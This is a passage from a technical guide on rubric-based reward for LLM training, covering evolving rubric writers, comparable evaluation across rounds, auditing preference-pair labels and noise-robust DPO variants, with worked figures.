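The version without existing rubrics still earned 34.0%, but did worse than the untrained model on three other benchmarks. On FollowBench, which tests whether answers obey explicit constraints, it met every constraint in 34.5% of cases, against 47.8% for the untrained model and 53.9% for the full method. Training on fixed rubrics also lowered the score, to 32.5%, so a model can lose skills outside the training data even without a free-running rubric writer. Part of the drop came from an earlier stage of supervised training, which had already lowered the score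 to 38.8%.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) lets the writer see the current answers before it writes. If a share $\bar v_m$ of the answers meets criterion $m$, the first part of the writer's reward is

$$R_{\text{split}}=\frac{\sum_m w_m\,\bar v_m(1-\bar v_m)}{\sum_m w_m}$$

A criterion that half the answers meet adds 0.25 to the reward before weighting, and one that they all meet adds nothing. A criterion that splits the answers is rewarded whichever answers it favours. For example, "hides the error" and "handles the error" could divide eight coding attempts into the same two groups and earn the same reward, though one criterion favours the wrong group.

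To correct the direction, the system applies the new rubric to other answers to the same question whose ranking it already knows. The writer doesn't see those answers. If they score $S_1$ to $S_n$, from the best answer to the worst, the second part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{anchor}}=\sum_{i<j}\frac{\log\sigma(S_i-S_j)}{(j-i)\,2^{\,i-1}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with the most weight on telling apart the answers near the top. In tests of the writer, both parts together gave an average accuracy of 58.1%. Removing the known rankings lowered it to 56.9%, and removing the reward for splits lowered it to 52.7%. The rankings added less than the reward for splits, but only they can show the writer whether a criterion should count for or against an answer.

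A Qwen3-8B policy trained this way won 67.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 58.5% for one trained on fixed rubrics that a 235-billion-parameter model had written from the questions alone. A second experiment tested more directly whether renewing the writer helps. After one round, the same policy trained further with either the old writer or one updated on that policy's answers. The updated writer gave better results on all four writing benchmarks. This is good evidence that one renewal helps, but it doesn't establish that the advantage continues over many rounds.

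The paper also describes a test in WeChat's search service, where the new model beat the previous production model on usage measures. The paper gives no figures, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the changing rubric from that of the rest of the new training.

### Criteria that lapse and return

RuHarness, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, keeps one pool of criteria for the whole agent and selects which to use each round. A model reads failed attempts and proposes criteria for faults that occur across several tasks. A judge then checks each criterion on the current attempts without seeing whether they succeeded, and marks each attempt as satisfying the criterion, violating it, or never reaching a situation where it applied.

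The system first checks each new criterion and rejects it if it rarely applies, misses the failed attempts, or flags successes and failures alike. The remaining criteria start on probation and become active if they prove useful. An active criterion becomes dormant when the fault it detects stops appearing, and it can return if the fault reappears. The system retires criteria that remain uninformative.

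It ranks active criteria by

$$U = D + 0.5\,C + P + 0.5\,N - 0.5\,\text{Red}$$

where $D$ measures how well the criterion separates successful from failed attempts, $C$ is the share of current failures it covers, $P$ is how well it predicts failure, $N$ is its coverage of new failures, and $\text{Red}$ is its redundancy with other criteria. With invented values of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.3, "runs the tests" scores 0.20 once most attempts do it. "Checks a century year such as 1900", with values of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, scores 1.40. To avoid trusting a high value based on a few attempts, the system ranks criteria by a cautious estimate, the 20th percentile of the plausible values. It uses the top ten.

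The criteria guide changes to the agent's *harness* (the instructions, tools and memory around the model), not to the model's weights. The system proposes up to three sets of changes each round and keeps the best only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks by more than 0.05. It doesn't check the criteria this way, so a poor criterion can remain in the pool even when the system rejects the changes based on it.

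With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, RuHarness averaged 53.7% on held-out tasks in five areas, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method and 44.2% for the unchanged agent. With GLM-4.7-Flash, RuHarness reached 38.0% and the best competitor 32.7%. The corresponding software engineering scores for Qwen were 63.9% and 58.3%, a difference of probably two tasks, since every published percentage in that column is a multiple of 1/36. The consistent lead across areas is more persuasive than the lead in any one area, but the competing methods differ from RuHarness in more than their criteria.

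A team training weights could use the same system of dormant criteria. The team could replace a saturated criterion such as "runs the tests" with narrower ones, as *RuACT* does, but if it deleted the original, nothing would penalize the policy for later ceasing to run tests. The judge should keep checking dormant criteria on a sample of attempts each round, and the team should restore any criterion that attempts start to fail.

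Revising the rubric may not help. In RubricOpt, another system from October 2026, the revised rubric gave mixed results compared with continuing to train on the old one. A team needs to make the same comparison before adopting a new rubric, because a policy may improve during the next round whichever rubric it uses. The team can reuse the two-copy test described for new tasks, training one copy with the old rubric and the other with the revised one. If the difference in reference scores is within the measurement error, the team can keep the old rubric, which takes less work.

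### Keeping the rounds comparable

Training scores can't be compared between rounds if the rubric changes. Suppose every attempt in round 5 meets the date-parser rubric's four criteria, for 9 points out of 9. The team then adds "tests the year 1900" with a weight of 3. The same attempts earn $9/12 = 0.75$ on the new rubric. If 40% of the attempts in round 6 include the new test and all still meet the old criteria, the average is 0.85. The training score falls from 1.00 to 0.85, even though the policy improved from 0.75 to 0.85 on the new rubric.

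The opposite mistake is for the rubric writer to learn to produce easier criteria. This is harder to notice because the score can rise while the attempts stay the same.

The solution is a separate, fixed evaluation rubric that people write before the first round. Like any reference measure, it is not used in training. Rezaei and colleagues evaluated their policies this way, on held-out questions with only the original human-written criteria. A team that uses a fixed rubric to anchor the rubric writer, as Ding and colleagues do, needs another one for evaluation, because the anchor affects training.

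A fixed rubric can saturate too, and it may omit a fault that nobody expected. If reviewers discover the problem with 1900 in round 6, the team should create a second version of the evaluation rubric, score stored attempts from every accepted policy with it, and report the two series separately, rather than edit the original and continue the same graph. To do this, the team must keep the attempts as well as their scores. It should do the same for hidden tests when someone adds a case.

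Each stored preference pair should also include the version of the rubric used to judge it. An attempt that won under the old rubric may lose once the year 1900 counts, so mixing labels from the two versions would give the preference model contradictory examples of the same comparison. Because the team stores its verdicts by criterion, it only has to judge the old pairs on the new criterion and recalculate the winners.

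## Auditing the preference pairs

Wrong labels teach the preference model the wrong preferences, so a team should check its stored pairs before a long run and again whenever progress stops. The team can estimate the error rate from a random sample and look for the causes in a separate sample of suspicious pairs.

### Estimating the error rate

The team draws 200 pairs at random from its current training set and has people relabel them. Reviewers see the task and the two attempts in random order, but not the judge's verdict, its reasons or any scores, because someone who has just read a fluent argument for one attempt tends to agree with it. Each reviewer picks the better attempt overall, or says there is no real difference, and then applies the rubric one criterion at a time. Two people review every pair separately, and a third settles their disagreements.

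Suppose the reviewers' final labels contradict the stored ones in 34 of the 200 pairs (an invented number, like the others in this audit). The error rate is then 17%, with a 95% interval of

$$0.17 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17\times 0.83}{200}}$$

or about 12 to 22%. In a set of 5,000 pairs, that means roughly 600 to 1,100 wrong labels. An interval of plus or minus 3 points would take about 600 reviewed pairs. The team should count pairs with no real difference separately, since their labels are arbitrary rather than wrong, and store them as ties.

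Reviewers make mistakes too. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) reports that annotators agree on only about 63% of pairs in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chat answers. The paper treats this figure as the ceiling for an automatic labeller, but the real ceiling is probably higher. If every pair has a right answer and two annotators err independently and equally often, 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time, so a perfect labeller would agree with either of them about 75% of the time.

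The same reasoning corrects the audit. If the judge and the reviewers disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, and the reviewers are wrong on a share $h$, the judge's error rate is

$$e = \frac{d-h}{1-2h}$$

With $d = 17\%$ and $h = 5\%$, it is about 13%. This estimate also assumes that the judge's errors and the reviewers' errors are independent. If they all miss that the date parser mishandles the year 1900, the audit will count a wrong label as right, so reviewers should run the code as well as read it.

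### Finding the causes

The team can find suspicious pairs by searching its stored verdicts. It assigns each pair to the first table row that fits, then has people review 40 pairs from each row.

| Suspicious pairs | Share of all pairs | Wrong labels in 40 | Contribution to the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A criterion's verdict changes with the order | 10% | 14 | 3.5 points |
| The pair is part of a cycle | 5% | 12 | 1.5 points |
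| One record is more than twice as long as the other | 15% | 14 | 5.3 points |
| The two patches are nearly identical | 10% | 12 | 3.0 points |
| The criteria favour one attempt and the overall verdict the other | 3% | 16 | 1.2 points |

The reviewers find 68 wrong labels in these 200 pairs, or 34%. This isn't the error rate for the whole dataset, because the team deliberately sampled pairs that were likely to be mislabeled. Multiplying each row's error rate by its share of all pairs estimates how much it adds to the dataset's errors. Pairs whose criteria conflict with the overall verdict have the most errors in the sample, but pairs with large differences in length contribute over four times as many to the dataset, so the team should start there. If the judge chose the longer attempt in 13 of the 14 wrong labels among the length pairs, it's fairly clear that a bias toward length is the cause.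 The rates are rough, since 14 out of 40 has an interval of about 15 percentage points either way.

The reviewers' separate answers help distinguish a bad judge from a bad rubric. If they mark every criterion as the judge did but prefer the other attempt overall, the rubric omits something or has the wrong weights. If they mark a criterion differently, either the judge has misapplied it or the criterion is worded too vaguely. Mixing in some ordinary pairs also helps, because reviewers who know every pair is suspicious may start searching for hidden faults in whichever attempt looks better.

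### Random and systematic errors

Suppose attempt A truly beats attempt B 90% of the time, and chance flips 20% of the labels. A then wins

$$0.9\times 0.8 + 0.1\times 0.2 = 74\%$$

of the recorded comparisons, and the gap between their fitted Bradley-Terry scores falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Larger gaps shrink more. An attempt that truly wins 99% of the time gets a gap of 1.35 instead of 4.60, so it now looks only slightly better than one that wins 90%.

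Random flips don't change the order, however, because an attempt that truly wins more than half the time still wins more than half of the recorded comparisons. They mainly increase the amount of data needed. When two attempts are close in quality, a flip rate of $\epsilon$ multiplies the information in each label by $(1-2\epsilon)^2$. At 20% this factor is 0.36, so the team needs about 2.8 times as many pairs to measure the gap equally well.

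Extra data doesn't fix systematic errors. Suppose the judge compares pairs in which only one attempt handles the year 1900 correctly, and it picks the wrong attempt 70% of the time because that attempt's code is shorter. The preference model will learn to score the correct attempt 0.85 lower. With 100 such pairs, the 95% interval around that 70% is plus or minus 9 points. With 10,000 it is plus or minus 0.9, so the extra data only makes the estimate of the wrong preference more precise. These pairs might make up 2% of the dataset and barely affect the overall error rate, but the policy trains on the resulting scores and will learn to write more code that mishandles 1900.

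### Repairing the criterion and relabelling by hand

If many errors share a cause, the team should fix that cause. Here, the readability criterion may be leading the judge to reward short code, and the team could rewrite it to ask whether a reader can follow how the code handles each kind of year. The judge then re-scores only readability on the old pairs, and the new wording applies to every later verdict. The team should test the old and new wording on the same human-labelled pairs, excluding those used to diagnose the problem.

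Relabelling by hand works well for small groups of pairs with many errors. In the invented audit, the criteria conflict with the overall verdict in 150 of 5,000 pairs. People could review all 150 for less than the cost of the audit and lower the error rate by about 1.2 points. If no rewording gets the judge to notice a difference, such as how the code handles the year 1900, hidden tests or people have to supply the labels.

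### Dropping doubtful pairs

Dropping a pair makes sense if reviewers see no difference between the attempts and the training method can't use ties. Dropping pairs because they are hard is riskier. Two nearly identical patches may differ only in the line that handles 1900, and after several rounds that line may be what the policy most needs to learn. Dropping the nearly identical patches in the table would remove 28 correct labels for every 12 wrong ones.

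Many filters use the labeller's confidence to decide which pairs to drop. Galatolo and Beloucif tried this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activations. They trained the probe on at most 500 labelled pairs and used it to label about 50,000 more. Filtering by confidence brought "only marginal precision gains", so they kept every pair. On two of the three datasets, the probe's errors were concentrated in pairs of similar length, which they consider the most subjective. An LLM judge's confidence may be more informative than the probe's, so it is worth testing whether the filter helps with a judge.

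The team can run that test on the random audit sample. Suppose the judge is wrong on 20% of the pairs in its less confident half and 14% in its more confident half. By the information formula, the full set carries $(1-0.34)^2 = 0.44$ times as much information as a fully correct dataset, while the confident half alone carries $0.5\times(1-0.28)^2 = 0.26$. If the two error rates were 32% and 2%, dropping the doubtful half would help slightly, raising the figure from 0.44 to 0.46, but keeping both halves and weighting each in proportion to $1-2\epsilon$ would raise it to 0.53. These figures hold only if errors within each half are random. If the judge is wrong more often than right on some identifiable group, the team should relabel that group or leave it out.

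### When two internal signals agree

Another filter keeps a pair only if two signals favour the same attempt. A policy trained with DPO can provide both signals, one by acting as a judge and the other through the implicit reward from DPO. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* compared the two during three rounds of training on Mistral-7B and found that they disagreed on 50 to 52% of the new pairs. The model's judging was right only about half the time on RewardBench, which would explain the disagreement. If one signal is no better than chance and errors are independent, the two agree half the time however good the other is.

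The remedy was to penalise disagreement between the two signals and run DPO only on pairs where they agreed. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7%. Answers also doubled in length. The evidence for the filter itself is modest, because in the last round the win rate rose from 18.5% to 24.9% with the full method and to 22.4% without DPO on the agreed pairs.

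Agreement is strong evidence only if the signals make different mistakes. If one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%, and their errors are independent, they agree on 62% of pairs and are right on 90% of those. Two signals from one model share many errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence, and it becomes weaker still once training rewards them for agreeing. The team should measure accuracy on the agreed pairs in its audit and have people judge some of the pairs where the signals disagree.

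### Using a few human labels to correct the rest

Two methods from June 2026 use a small set of human labels to find and flip wrong verdicts elsewhere. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, start from verdicts that people have confirmed. Positive-unlabelled learning means learning from known positive examples and a larger mixed group without labels. Their method, PUAudit, works in three steps:

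1. A frozen preference model turns each answer into a vector. Subtracting the loser's vector from the winner's gives the direction of the judge's preference.
2. The method matches the unchecked directions with the confirmed ones at the lowest total distance. It leaves part of the unchecked group unmatched, based on an estimate of how often the judge is wrong.
3. It flips a verdict if its match score is less than half the highest score.

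This works if correct preferences point in similar directions and the judge's biases point elsewhere. That may not hold for code, where one attempt can be better because it adds a missing test and another because it removes an unnecessary edit.

On programming questions, PUAudit raised agreement with people from 58.4% to 67.9% with Mistral-7B as the judge and from 67.6% to 70.0% with Qwen2.5-7B. Agreement rose on all six types of question for Mistral and on four for Qwen. With Llemma-7B, a mathematics model, agreement on one type fell from 64.2% to 52.3%. The largest gain on any type was Mistral's, from 37.6% to 63.5%, but reversing all of Mistral's original verdicts on those questions would have given 62.4%.

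*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method meant to avoid relying on a fixed group of trusted examples. The method updates its estimates in rounds. It trains a small network to predict whether each verdict matches human preference, adjusts the predictions using similar pairs, and asks people to check pairs whose predictions are uncertain. On 2,949 coding comparisons, about 101 human checks raised GPT-5.4's agreement with people from 63.9% to 67.2%, a net gain of about 97 correct labels. Checking 101 random pairs and fixing the errors would have gained about 36.

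The rise was much larger for Qwen2.5-7B, from 53.7% to 77.7% with about 279 checks, though results varied by nearly 10 points between runs. Some of this gain may come from the preference model that supplies the vectors, which had already learned from other preference data. The coding comparison includes four simpler classifiers, which all made GPT-5.4's labels worse despite using 590 human labels. It leaves out the obvious alternative of letting the preference model pick the winners.

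AURA can also make the labels worse. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the full method flipped 164 verdicts and raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%. Without the step that passes evidence from trusted pairs to similar ones, it flipped 2,250 verdicts and agreement fell to 53.4%. Choosing the human checks at random instead of by uncertainty lowered agreement by only half a point. A team using either method should set aside some human labels and apply the flips only if they raise agreement with those labels. Both methods' results measure agreement on chat answers, so they don't show whether an agent trained on the corrected labels improves.

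### Correcting the loss

Instead of changing labels, the team can change how training uses them. Robust DPO, which Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proposed in 2024, assumes that chance flips every label with the same probability $\epsilon$. Let $m$ be the DPO margin, which is $\beta$ times the difference between the winner's and loser's log-ratios, and let $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ be the ordinary loss. The corrected loss is

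$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)-\epsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct label. In the example where A wins 74% of recorded comparisons, setting $\epsilon = 0.2$ recovers the true rate as $(0.74-0.2)/0.6 = 90\%$. The team can take $\epsilon$ from its random audit, but the result is sensitive to it. The ends of the audit's interval, 12% and 22%, would give win rates of 82% and 93%.

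The correction makes systematic errors worse. On the pairs about the year 1900, the correct attempt wins only 30% of recorded comparisons. Correcting for an assumed 20% random flip rate lowers that to $(0.30-0.2)/0.6 = 17\%$, which strengthens the preference for the wrong attempt. Xia and colleagues' correction uses human labels instead of an assumed rate, so it can handle such errors if people have labelled enough of the affected pairs.

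The robust DPO loss also has no minimum on a single pair. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, it eventually falls by about a third of a point for each extra point of margin, so a policy that memorises its pairs can keep lowering it indefinitely. The label smoothing loss, $(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(m)+\epsilon\,\ell(-m)$, is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. Galatolo and Beloucif tested label smoothing by training a 0.6-billion-parameter model with DPO on their probe's labels and comparing it with one trained on the original labels. Smoothing of 0.4 cut the share of comparisons it lost from 63% to 32.8%, but the share it won rose only from 17% to 24.6%, and the rest were ties.

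They recommend IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less, as the method that best tolerates wrong labels, but their own results make this doubtful. On both of the other datasets, models trained with IPO on random labels beat those trained on the probe's labels at all five model sizes, a result that tolerance for wrong labels can't explain.

### Treating each pair as right, flipped or tied

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, estimate the correction separately for each pair. They standardise the margin as $z$, by subtracting its running average and dividing by its running standard deviation. They then give the pair three weights that add up to 1:

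$$q_{\text{keep}}\propto c_1e^{z/\tau_1},\qquad q_{\text{flip}}\propto c_2e^{-z/\tau_1},\qquad q_{\text{tie}}\propto c_3e^{-|z|/\tau_2}$$

The constants $c$ set the starting weights, and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ control how quickly the weights respond to $z$. The loss is

$$L = q_{\text{keep}}\,\ell(m)+q_{\text{flip}}\,\ell(-m)+q_{\text{tie}}\log\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first term reinforces the label, the second reverses it, and the third pulls the margin towards zero. Training starts with ordinary DPO and later mixes in this loss, mostly for pairs where one weight is clearly larger than the others.

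To test it, Cho and colleagues swapped the winner and loser at random in 5 to 30% of pairs. They compared the trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with one trained by ordinary DPO on the unswapped data. ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with filtering, and RE-PO reweights the two possible directions. The win rates on Vicuna, a set of 80 chat questions, were:

| Labels swapped | ROPO | RE-PO | PLC-DPO |
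| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 55.6% | 46.9% | 66.9% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 65.6% |
| 20% | 65.0% | 40.6% | 71.3% |
| 30% | 56.9% | 38.8% | 61.9% |

PLC-DPO led at every noise level, but with 80 questions the uncertainty is about 11 points, which is larger than its lead over ROPO at 20% and 30% noise. The paper also tests a baseline called rDPO, but it cites different work for rDPO than for robust DPO, so the rDPO results can't be used to assess the formula above.

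PLC-DPO also won about 61% of comparisons with DPO on average on data with no swapped labels. This may be because the data contained natural errors, or because the method restrains the policy in some other way. A preference model judged most of these comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter model's answers on Vicuna, the win rate was 76.9% with the preference model as judge and 61.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

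In an ablation with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, down-weighting uncertain pairs without reversing any gave an average win rate of 53.4%, compared with 59.0% for the full method. This favours correcting pairs over only down-weighting them, but the average covers four test sets that Cho and colleagues chose because they showed the clearest trend. On two of the sets they left out, the full method lost to ordinary DPO.

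Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit. When they swapped only 5% of the labels, the flip weights made up 26.5% of the total. Standardising the margins probably contributes to this. If the average margin is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a pair with a margin of 0.2 has $z = -1$, which counts as evidence for a flip even though the policy favours the labelled winner.

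The flip weight ranks pairs better than chance. With 20% of labels swapped, a swapped pair had a higher weight than an unswapped one 73% of the time. If the scores behind that ranking are roughly normal, about 42% of the top fifth would be swapped pairs. Flipping the whole top fifth would correct about 8 of every 100 labels in the full set and break about 12. The top fifth would still be a good place to find pairs to review, since its error rate is about twice the overall rate.

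### How far artificial flips resemble real errors

After random swaps, most labels on similar pairs are still right, so the policy learns the majority pattern and the swapped labels stand out. But if the judge is usually wrong about some kind of attempt, the policy learns the mistake and the few correct labels stand out instead, so PLC-DPO could reverse them.

The available comparisons suggest that results with artificial errors don't reliably predict results with real ones. Xia and colleagues' correction worked better against random flips than against a weak model's errors, though the tasks were different. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of AURA, accuracy rose by 10 to 12 points each time, including when the errors depended on the content. On real coding comparisons, it rose by 3 points for one judge and 24 for another.

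A team can build a more realistic test from its own audit by taking pairs that hidden tests have labelled and adding the kinds of errors the reviewers found. For example, in pairs with a large difference in length, it flips labels only where the shorter attempt won, until 35% of that group is wrong. It then trains one copy of the policy with each remedy and another on the correct labels, and compares them all on the validation tasks.
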